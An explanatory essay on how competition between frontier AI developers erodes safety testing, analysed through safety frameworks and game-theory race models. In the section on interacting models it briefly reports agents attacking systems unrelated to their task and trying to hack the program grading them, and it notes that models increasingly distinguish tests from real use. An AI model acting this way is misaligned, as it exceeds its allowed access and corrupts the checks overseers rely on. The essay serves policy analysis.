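# How competition between AI developers lets one company's release raise the risk from others

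## How one company's release can change the risk taken by another

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others compete for customers and staff, and each new model puts pressure on the developer's rivals. A company under that pressure may test its next model for less time, accept weaker protections or release it sooner. The race effect is the change that one developer's advance or release causes in the risk another developer takes. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercial race to the bottom can make the dangers of AI more acute.

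In a hypothetical case, Company A releases a model that is clearly better at writing software than any other on sale. Company B has a model almost ready and has planned eight weeks of safety testing. B's managers now expect to lose several large customers within the month, so they cut the testing to three weeks and release the model. B's model can break into a hospital's computer network with very little human help, which a test scheduled for week six would have revealed.

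Suppose that with eight weeks of testing, B's model would have had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the following year, and that with three weeks it has a 3 percent chance. A's release has then raised the risk from B's model by two percentage points, even if A's own model is perfectly safe.

### From A's release to B's risk

A's release can change the loss that B expects, which can change B's decision and, in turn, B's chance of causing harm. Each step needs its own evidence, because any of them may fail to occur.

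B's managers act on the loss they expect, which may be larger or smaller than the actual loss. The most obvious loss is of customers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that a company that delays a model for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the owners and managers of AI startups probably feel pressure to survive as well as to dominate the market, and that the two pressures together push care about rare disasters further below the efficient level. B may also fear losing staff, or influence over how the rest of the industry works, since engineers and regulators pay attention to the leading company.

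B's decision can then change in three ways. One is that B may spend less time on testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the pattern in the invented case as a general one, in which a competitor announces a breakthrough and others respond with quick releases that often cut planned safety evaluations short. This is more a description of incentives than a measurement. Short testing alone is also weak evidence of a race effect, because testing may have become faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, but the company's head of preparedness credited automation with helping it strike a good balance. If automated tests can do in three weeks what people did in eight, B loses nothing by stopping after three weeks.

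B can also keep its tests the same and change how it responds to the results. Developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. They also choose those protections, such as filters, limits on access and security against theft of the model. B could test for the full eight weeks, find the hospital break-in, and decide that it falls just short of the threshold or that a filter that blocks most such requests is enough.

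The release date is the last of the three. An early date may leave engineers too little time to finish the safeguards, and it also starts the public's exposure sooner. Analysts describe exposure with a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe in that year is 1 − e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 11 percent. If B releases five weeks early, the public is exposed to any hazard from B's model for five more weeks. B could offset some of this by opening the model only to a small group of vetted customers at first, so an earlier date need not mean a higher risk.

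The five lost weeks of testing add to the risk of harm only if the missing tests would have caught the dangerous ability and B would have acted on the finding, and neither is certain. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in the real world, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Poor tests make this part of the race effect smaller, because even the full eight weeks would not have removed much of the danger.

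### When a rival's advance makes a company more careful

The race effect is not positive by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competitive pressure may affect evaluation, safety margins and the timing of deployment, among other things, but that competition does not always reduce safety. Liability, coordination between companies and the commercial value of a reliable product can all encourage companies to be safer. The paper concludes that analysts have to establish the effect in the particular setting they are assessing.

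The best-known argument for a beneficial effect is what Amodei (2026) calls the Race to the Top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It works partly through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar dynamic among customers. Amodei is an interested party, and he doesn't say how many practices have been adopted. But the mechanism is plausible, and it uses the same channels as the harmful one, since B can fear losing engineers to a more careful rival as well as to a faster one. A company does most to improve others' practices when it leads, but Amodei grants that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

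Companies can also slow down out of caution. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. How much such a delay lowers the total danger depends on what other companies do in the meantime. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all the labs jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way, and under some ways of dividing the prize, their responses may not reinforce its restraint at all.

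Competition can push AI developers into a race, but it also has benefits that would be lost without rivals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed in November 2026, says commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

A developer's standalone risk is the risk it would pose if it had no rivals. B's eight-week plan does not show what that risk would be, because B was already competing with A when it made the plan. Without competitors, B might have tested for twenty weeks, or for only four because no careful rival would make it look bad. The example therefore measures only how one release affects a company already in a race. Estimating the effect of the whole race would require a comparison with what B would have done without rivals, which nobody can observe directly.

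### What safety frameworks measure

Most of the leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy that is supposed to govern decisions like B's. It states which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. These documents are built around if-then commitments. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help a novice to build a biological weapon, the company will add tighter security, restrictions on use and real-time monitoring.

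OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

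Under these rules, a company tests its own models, compares the results with its own threshold and applies its own safeguards. Laws have begun to cover the same practices, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice. Such frameworks normally treat rivals' conduct as fixed. Some contain clauses about what competitors do, but the usual assessment has no step where company A's staff ask how much testing company B will drop once A releases its model.

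A rival's release can change a company's risk assessment if the company measures marginal rather than absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws on a product-safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A model's absolute risk is its total risk under this definition, and its marginal risk is the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline, such as the models already available. If criminals can already get nearly the same help from company A's model, company B's model adds little risk. B can then truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero while selling a model that could help criminals shut down a hospital.

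According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft's overall assessment of a model also considers how much capability the model adds to tools and information already available, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The evaluators object that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds comparisons with existing technology in most frontier frameworks and warns that they can gradually normalize intolerable risks, because each new model only has to look acceptable compared with the last one.

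The marginal measure still makes sense for B's decision about whether to release, because harm that would happen anyway is no argument against releasing. But A's release affects the two measures in opposite directions. It raises B's absolute risk, because B now tests for only three weeks, and it lowers the marginal risk that B reports, because it raises the baseline. Someone who read only the marginal figures could conclude that A's release had made B safer.

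### Addition, shared flaws and interacting models

Several other things make an industry with many developers more dangerous than one with a single developer, and they are easy to mistake for the race effect.

The simplest way a second company raises total risk is by adding its own chance of an accident, which it would do even if neither company had heard of the other. Gan's model separates this effect from the effect companies have on each other's behavior. Under one of its assumptions, that every lab at the frontier brings a fixed hazard, adding labs can lead each of them to put a smaller share of its computing power into research, and so race less hard. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. A rise in total risk as companies enter the market therefore doesn't prove that they are making each other reckless.

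A shared cause can also create problems at several companies at once. Suppose that A and B trained on similar data and that both models have the same flaw, which lets an attacker persuade them to ignore their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues write that models different companies built separately may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. The two models would then tend to fail at around the same time, but B's model would have had the flaw even if A had never released its own, so the timing is not evidence of how B reacted to A.

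Released models may also act on one another. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without constant direction, could deceive, attack or join forces with another company's agent. The nearest documented case involves the agents of a single developer. Amodei recounts that in the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Such harm comes from what models do once they are running, whereas the race effect starts earlier, when B's managers shorten the test schedule, and would exist even if the two companies' models never interacted.

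One accident can involve all of these. If the tests that B dropped would have exposed a blind spot that its model shares with A's, the flaw has a shared cause, but its presence in a released product is a race effect. To identify the race effect, an investigator has to ask what B would have decided if A had not released its model.

### Total risk and how to record it

Experts rank competition high among the dangers from AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They used a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6 percent) that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organizations and governments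 carry on as they are. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers caution that these estimates summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

The figure also does not measure the race effect. The study's definition covers companies and states that rush to develop, deploy and apply AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. But the experts did not have to say how much of the danger would remain if each developer ignored the others.

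Separating that part out requires the aggregate risk, which is the chance of catastrophe from all developers together over a stated period. Aggregate risk is superadditive when it exceeds the sum of the developers' standalone risks. In the invented case, it is superadditive if B would also have chosen eight weeks with no rivals, because A's release then adds two points that neither company's standalone risk includes. Real companies may respond less than B did, or in the opposite direction. So one question is whether the race effect makes aggregate risk superadditive among real developers.

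The other is whether any method of risk accounting can record the difference and assign it to someone. A's assessment covers only A's model, so it leaves out the five weeks of testing that B gave up. B's assessment might show the extra two points, but only as B's own risk and only if B knows what it failed to test. If B measures against a baseline that includes A's model, much of the increase may be missing from B's assessment too.

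## Why the reward for being first makes developers give up safety

Company B cut its testing because its managers expected to lose customers to A. Economists and researchers on AI risk have modeled this kind of decision as a game in which each company chooses once between speed and safety, without seeing what its rivals choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can leave every company worse off than they would be under other choices. A and B might both prefer that each test for eight weeks, yet both stop after three, because either would lose customers if it alone went back to eight. The outcome can be different in games where companies watch each other and adjust over time.

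### Giving up safety to win the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published as a journal article in 2016, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Much of the later work builds on this model or disputes it. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers are assumed to do no damage, however careless they were, which limits what the model can show about total risk.

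Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, so a team gains little by reducing safety. The hostility between teams, e, runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, and this happens at

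s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and maximum hostility, two teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. Five teams choose s = 0.4, which makes a disaster 60 percent likely. Each of the five is less likely to be the winner, so each has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be. Halving the hostility among the five brings the chance of disaster down to 20 percent.

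Disaster is usually more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, μ = 2 and maximum hostility, the chance of disaster is zero when no team knows any capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and about 42 percent when all capabilities are public. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to improve its chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is only as high as its lead over the second team divided by the hostility level e, so the leader takes less care in a close race. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if hostility is low and skill counts for little. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats a large field.

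The finding about information depends on the strong assumption that the smallest lead in score is enough to win. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relaxed this assumption in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by letting luck affect who wins. When a small lead no longer guarantees a win, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. An online post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, similarly criticizes a simple model of a race between two players with equal resources, and attributes its result to unrealistic assumptions. This criticism is reasonable for AI companies, because a developer that releases a month late loses some sales, but customers can switch to its model when it arrives.

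The link between a company's lead and its safety is more robust, and policymakers can use it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to a single company can produce any desired level of safety, because a company that is far ahead can be careful and still win. Making computing power cheaper for everyone can instead reduce safety, if more capable systems take enough extra work to make safe.

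### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team is in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines whether a company would want to be in it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or beyond the human level. In the paper's model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for making AGI safe.

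They compare industries that have the same total resources but different numbers of firms. When more firms share the resources, they put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This happens for much the same reason as with the five teams. A firm's safety spending protects it only if that firm reaches AGI first.

Whether the firms can expect to gain from AGI also depends on how many of them there are. Above a critical number, AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well join the race and hope to win.

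In an invented example, a company gains 100 if it wins the race, and every company loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. Four companies are racing, which creates a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, and a fifth is deciding whether to join. If it stays out, its expected loss is 30. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32 percent, but the company has a one-in-five chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. Its expected loss is then 32 − 0.68 × 0.2 × 100, or 18.4. So it joins, even though it would prefer that no company raced.

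The result depends heavily on how much danger the company adds by joining the race. In the example it adds two percentage points, so the company would stay out if the loss from a catastrophe were greater than 680. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme case, where the danger is the same whatever one player does. The expected loss from a catastrophe then doesn't affect the player's decision, so players race no matter how large that loss is. This case is more plausible for a company far behind the leaders than for one of the three or four at the front, whose own next model may be the dangerous one.

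The model could also explain why the heads of AI companies warn about AI while spending billions to build it. A firm above the critical number would gain from a rule that slowed everyone, so it can sincerely ask for regulation out of self-interest and keep racing until the rule is in place.

Giving each firm more money and computing power always brings AGI sooner. In an industry below the critical size, it also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. Above the critical size, it makes a catastrophe more likely. This is probably because a firm in a small industry expects to profit from AGI and uses some of the extra resources to protect that profit, while a firm in a crowded one mainly wants to stop others from getting there first. A government that restricted computing power could therefore make a small industry more dangerous.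 Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

In some models, adding rivals can reduce the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyzes players who choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology, where the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. One developer is safer than two. But when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, two is usually the most dangerous number, and further players make everyone more careful. With N equal players, slightly loosening restrictions raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. Yet a player who loosens beyond the rest raises the danger by the full amount however many rivals it has. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team's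 carelessness matters less to it as more teams compete, because the team is less likely to win.

In Polborn's model, a player with tighter restrictions than some rival gains no safety from them, because the rival's looser restrictions already set the danger. It does better by loosening its own. All the players therefore end up with the same level of restriction, and the most reckless one determines which levels can last. Real companies' risks are less closely tied, because a second careless developer adds danger of its own. Still, a manager who believes that a competitor has already made the world about as dangerous as it can get has little reason to hold back.

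### Releasing early or letting the rival go first

The models so far treat safety as a quantity that a company buys. Company B's decision was about timing, which *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models more directly. Two companies each have a product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each company can either release its product or test it privately. A test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss a flaw in an unsafe one. Release always reveals whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product.

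A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives. This first-mover advantage is the extra profit or influence a developer gains by releasing before rivals. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect one in AI. Early users supply data that improve the model, a strong model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits. The two products may also share flaws, because many AI systems are built on a few underlying models.

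The payoffs below come from Choi and colleagues' formulas, with invented numbers. A safe product earns $1 billion per period across the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its sellers $1.2 billion in liability. The products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 50 percent chance of each.

In the first case, the test catches every flaw and the leader keeps 90 percent of the market. If both companies release early, each makes $500 million in each of the two periods if the products are safe and pays $600 million if they are unsafe, which averages $200 million. If both wait, they release only safe products and share one period's sales, which averages $250 million each. If one releases while its rival waits, it makes $1.9 billion over the two periods if its product is safe and pays $1.2 billion if it is unsafe. It averages $350 million, while the rival averages only $50 million.

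| One company's expected profit, in millions of dollars | Leader keeps 90%, test catches every flaw | Leader keeps 65%, test catches every flaw | Leader keeps 55%, test catches 90% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies release early | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| It releases early, rival waits | 350 | 225 | 175 |
| It waits, rival releases early | 50 | 175 | 225 |
| Both companies wait | 250 | 250 | 193 |

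When the leader keeps 90 percent, a company earns more by releasing early whatever its rival does. It earns $350 million instead of $250 million if the rival waits, and $200 million instead of $50 million if the rival releases. Both companies therefore release, and each earns $50 million less than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The public fares much worse than the companies, because the chance that an unsafe product reaches the market rises from zero to 50 percent.

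When the leader gets a 65 percent share, each company wants to do what the other does. It makes $250 million by waiting if its rival waits, but it would rather release than be left behind. This is partly because early release loses money on average in the first period, and two companies that release together share the loss. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore equilibria, and companies end up both releasing through what Choi and colleagues call FOMO, the fear of missing out. A believable assurance that the rival will wait would stop this kind of race. It wouldn't help in the 90 percent case, because a company that knew its rival was waiting would be even more eager to release.

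In the last column, being first is worth little and the test misses one flaw in ten, so the companies do the opposite. Both wait, each hoping the other will release first, because a company that waits can learn from its rival's product whether its own is safe. Economists call this free-riding. Together the companies would make slightly more if at least one released. If the test caught only 80 percent of flaws, waiting together would be worth $142 million to each company, and one would release while the other watched.

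Choi and colleagues call the failure to release "insufficient entry" because it falls short of what would maximize the companies' joint profit, but it may be good for the public. When both companies wait in the example, there is a 9.5 percent chance that an unsafe product gets past at least one of the two tests, compared with 50 percent if either company releases early. Choi and colleagues also find that when the harm to society is large, welfare is highest if neither company releases in the first period, unless second-period benefits count for much more than first-period benefits.

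Competition can thus make a developer more cautious by letting it free-ride on a rival's mistakes, but only if those mistakes are visible and survivable. A company can learn from a competitor's embarrassing chatbot, but if a competitor's model helps someone start a pandemic, there is little it can learn in time. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Shared flaws also give companies more reason to race when testing is good. Products that share flaws are more likely to both be safe, so the companies are more likely to compete in the second period, when a head start pays. With perfect tests and a 90 percent share for the leader, the expected gain from getting ahead is $200 million if the products share all their flaws and $100 million if their flaws are independent. Releasing an untested product loses $100 million on average in the first period. So with independent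 flaws, a company whose rival was waiting would expect to earn the same whether it released or waited.

Greater liability helps up to a point. In the 90 percent case, liability of more than $1.4 billion would turn the race into one driven by fear of missing out, and more than $1.8 billion would end it. But a company can't pay more than it has, and the harm from the worst accidents could exceed any developer's assets. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation may be needed to prevent premature release, particularly when fear of missing out is driving it.

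### How strong the pull of the contest is

None of this measures the pressure on real developers. Gan tries to estimate it for three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Gan then asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the hazard for a lab to accept the delay.

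The answer in the main calibration is 8.3 percent a month, meaning that the delay would have to lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Of this, 0.25 comes from discounting, since a lab prefers to receive its profits a month earlier. Another 0.50 comes from harm to others. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the delay must save three times as much before the lab thinks it worthwhile. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest, because a month's head start improves the lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. In symbols, the required reduction is

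Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With that κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Labs that set a common pace to maximize their joint payoff would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

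Racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6 percent chance.

The 7.5 is a remainder, though, and it depends on Gan's assumption that the contest explains why labs hurry. He supposes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, calculates the value of a month's delay at that pace, and sets the contest's strength high enough to explain why they don't delay. If labs really hurry because their managers think the danger is small, or because they overestimate the benefits of AI, the calculation will attribute that hurry to the contest too. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the required reduction falls to 1.7 percent a month, which leaves only about 1 point for the contest.

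The share of the extra danger that comes from the contest also depends on whether one first removes the contest or first makes labs count all the harm from their own speed. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If labs already count all the harm, racing carries a 33 percent risk, and removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. Neither order is the right one because the two forces multiply each other, so Gan averages the two shares. The contest's average share is 65 percent in the main case and 44 percent when the starting risk is 25 percent, so harm to others is on average the larger problem in the second case.

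No strength of contest reproduces the assumed race if the starting risk is below about 11.8 percent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the chance of catastrophe, but argues that the chance should be higher given a full-speed takeoff. The model's best-supported result is therefore the qualitative one that impatience and disregard for others would not by themselves make labs run this fast if the danger were as great as the scenario assumes.

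In Gan's main version, the share of computing power that labs spend on research rises with the number of labs, from 11 percent with two labs to 50 percent with three and 95 percent, the most the model allows, with four. Polborn, by contrast, found that two rivals were the worst case. The results differ largely because Gan divides a given level of industry hazard among the labs, so each new lab reduces the share for which the others are responsible.

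In each of the models, one company's caution can slow others, though by different amounts. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that competitors should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to a safer pace, because they have less to fear from a firm that won't suddenly overtake them. The commitment has to be credible because the firm would be tempted to speed up again once the others had slowed down. The researchers also suggest that a government project designed to put safety before speed could have the same effect.

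In Gan's calibration, a slowdown by one lab modestly reduces the risk. If one of the three labs cuts its research from 50 percent to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point reduction is 27 percent of the reduction if all three labs had to keep the first lab's pace. When the prize is small compared with what each lab has at stake anyway, a slight slowdown by one lab leads the others to speed up.

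### Whether safe products sell better

All of these models assume that working on safety puts a company at a disadvantage in the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) states openly that racing involves a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage. A natural objection is that customers want safe products. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its clients' records, so a developer that tests carefully might win more business than it loses by releasing later.

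Armstrong and colleagues' model can include a market preference for safe products. If the market gives back a fraction b of the score that a team loses by being safe, the team's score becomes c − (1 − b)s and the equilibrium level of safety becomes μ/((1 − b)en), still capped at 1. For the five hostile teams with μ = 2, a market that gave back half would cut the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. If it gave back everything, no team would have any reason to skimp on safety. The simple race therefore weakens under a moderate preference for safe products and disappears under a strong enough one.

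*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one possible source of such a reward. In the model, a company provides a language model, other firms build products on it, and all of them can invest in safety. A firm's profit is its sales minus its production costs, its safety-related costs and the fee it pays for access to the language model. The safety-related costs depend on how much the firm sells and on how much it and the provider have invested in safety. A firm with many users can therefore have a strong commercial reason to want a safer language model. However, CNAS (2026), a national security think tank in Washington, notes that different ways of making money from AI may lead customers to demand either more safety or less.

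Customers mostly reward safety that protects them. The hospital that B's model could break into may not be B's customer, and buyers who wanted a good programming assistant may be happy with the model. In Choi and colleagues' model, a safe product earns money and an unsafe one costs its seller money, but the seller bears only part of the harm to society, and the race can still occur. Gan's model leaves out sales during the race, so it cannot account for any commercial benefit from safety and may overstate the pressure to give it up.

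Making safety work easier or more effective doesn't fully translate into lower risk either. Gan tests the effect of making each month of safety research 25 percent more productive. The risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if a common rule also governed their speed. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

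*Against racing to AGI* accepts that speed reduces safety but argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, because the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. This is a good reason for a company to doubt its first impression of the payoffs. The argument would not help in the 90 percent case above, where both companies know the payoffs exactly and release anyway.

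Pressure from customers therefore protects some safety measures much better than others. A developer that stopped checking whether its model deletes users' files would soon get complaints, but if it stopped testing whether the model can attack a hospital, its customers would probably never know.

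## How developers respond when they can watch each other

Real developers, unlike the companies in the one-shot models, see each other's releases and can change course from month to month, so a company that slows down might lead others to do the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask when two profit-seeking rivals would stop voluntarily.

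### When each firm sees the other stop

In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Its hazard rate depends only on the leader's level, so a second firm close behind adds no danger. Because the danger comes from advancing to new levels, it ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

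Suppose that one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for a short time dt. If it stops now, it earns its current profit π every year from then on, which is worth π/r at a discount rate of r. If it continues, it still earns π during the time dt, and this exactly makes up for having to wait longer for its later profits. Those later profits grow by a proportion a × dt, where a is the rate at which the firm's own progress raises its profit. But with probability λ × dt, a disaster wipes them out. The net gain from continuing is

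(π/r)(a − λ)dt.

The firm should therefore continue only while its proportional profit growth exceeds the hazard rate. The discount rate changes the size of the gain but not whether there is one.

In an example with invented numbers, the logarithm of a firm's profit is 0.10 times its own technology level minus 0.06 times its rival's, so each level a firm gains raises its profit by about 10 percent and lowers its rival's by about 6 percent. Technology advances one level a year, and the hazard rate is 0.01 times the leader's level, or 10 percent a year at level 10.

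Each firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.10, so it keeps advancing until the hazard rate is also 0.10, at level 10. The cumulative hazard is then 0.01 × 10²/2 = 0.5, and the chance of a disaster by that point is 1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 39 percent. Two firms that cooperated to maximize their joint profit would also count the business each takes from the other. Their profits grow at only 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 when both advance, so they would stop at level 4, with about an 8 percent chance of disaster.

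| Where the firms stop | One firm's profit | Its rival's profit | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at level 4 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 8% |
| One at level 4, its rival at level 10 | 0.82 | 2.14 | 39% |
| Both at level 10 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 39% |

The table shows each firm's profits as a multiple of its starting profits, assuming no disaster happens. At a 5 percent discount rate, stopping together at level 4 is worth about 8 percent more to each firm than never starting. Stopping together at level 10 is worth about 4 percent less, because the higher profits don't make up for the risk of disaster.

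These firms go past level 4 even when they can watch each other. If one stops there, its rival sees this but still faces profit growth of 10 percent against a hazard of 4 percent, so it goes on alone to level 10. The firm that stopped has given up profit and is no safer. At level 10, each firm can stop knowing that its rival will see this and want to stop too, so neither goes further.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds generally. No matter how the firms play, the technology never advances past the level where a firm would stop if it always believed, mistakenly, that its rival was about to stop. The proof works backward from the last firm still active and extends to more than two firms. They also prove that the technology always reaches at least the level where a firm would stop if its rival never advanced. This is because, in their model, a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional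 gain from its own progress.

In the illustration, a firm whose rival never advances also stops at level 10, because the rival's level doesn't affect the firm's 10 percent gain. The two bounds therefore coincide, and every equilibrium ends at level 10. The race takes the technology no further than one firm would have taken it against an inactive rival, but it creates far more danger than a cooperating pair would. The apparent size of the race effect in this case depends on which comparison an analyst makes.

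The bounds move apart when having a close rival makes progress worth more to a firm. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a growing prize, and the share depends on its lead. With one set of values, a firm with an inactive rival stops at level 1.9, after a 44 percent chance of disaster. The upper bound is level 3.5, with a 78 percent chance, and the equilibrium they calculate ends there. In another example, better technology lowers the costs of two firms that sell the same product. The bounds are close together in this case, with chances of disaster of about 23 and 25 percent. Competition over market share can therefore add a lot of danger, while competition to cut costs may add very little.

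### When news of a stop is slow or a rival may never stop

An AI company can't be sure that a rival has stopped training a new model just because the rival hasn't released one. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a random delay between when a firm stops and when its rival finds out. Until the rival finds out, the firm that stopped loses business and is still exposed to the danger.

In the main example, the hazard is so high that each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did. If both kept racing, disaster would strike after one period on average. When news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 periods on average to reach its rival, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, although there are also equilibria in which they stop. With faster news, they stop in every equilibrium. Even at the 15-period limit, a firm that stops has only about a 1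 in 16 chance that its rival will find out before disaster strikes. It is still willing to stop because lasting profits are worth so much more than the few it would earn by racing.

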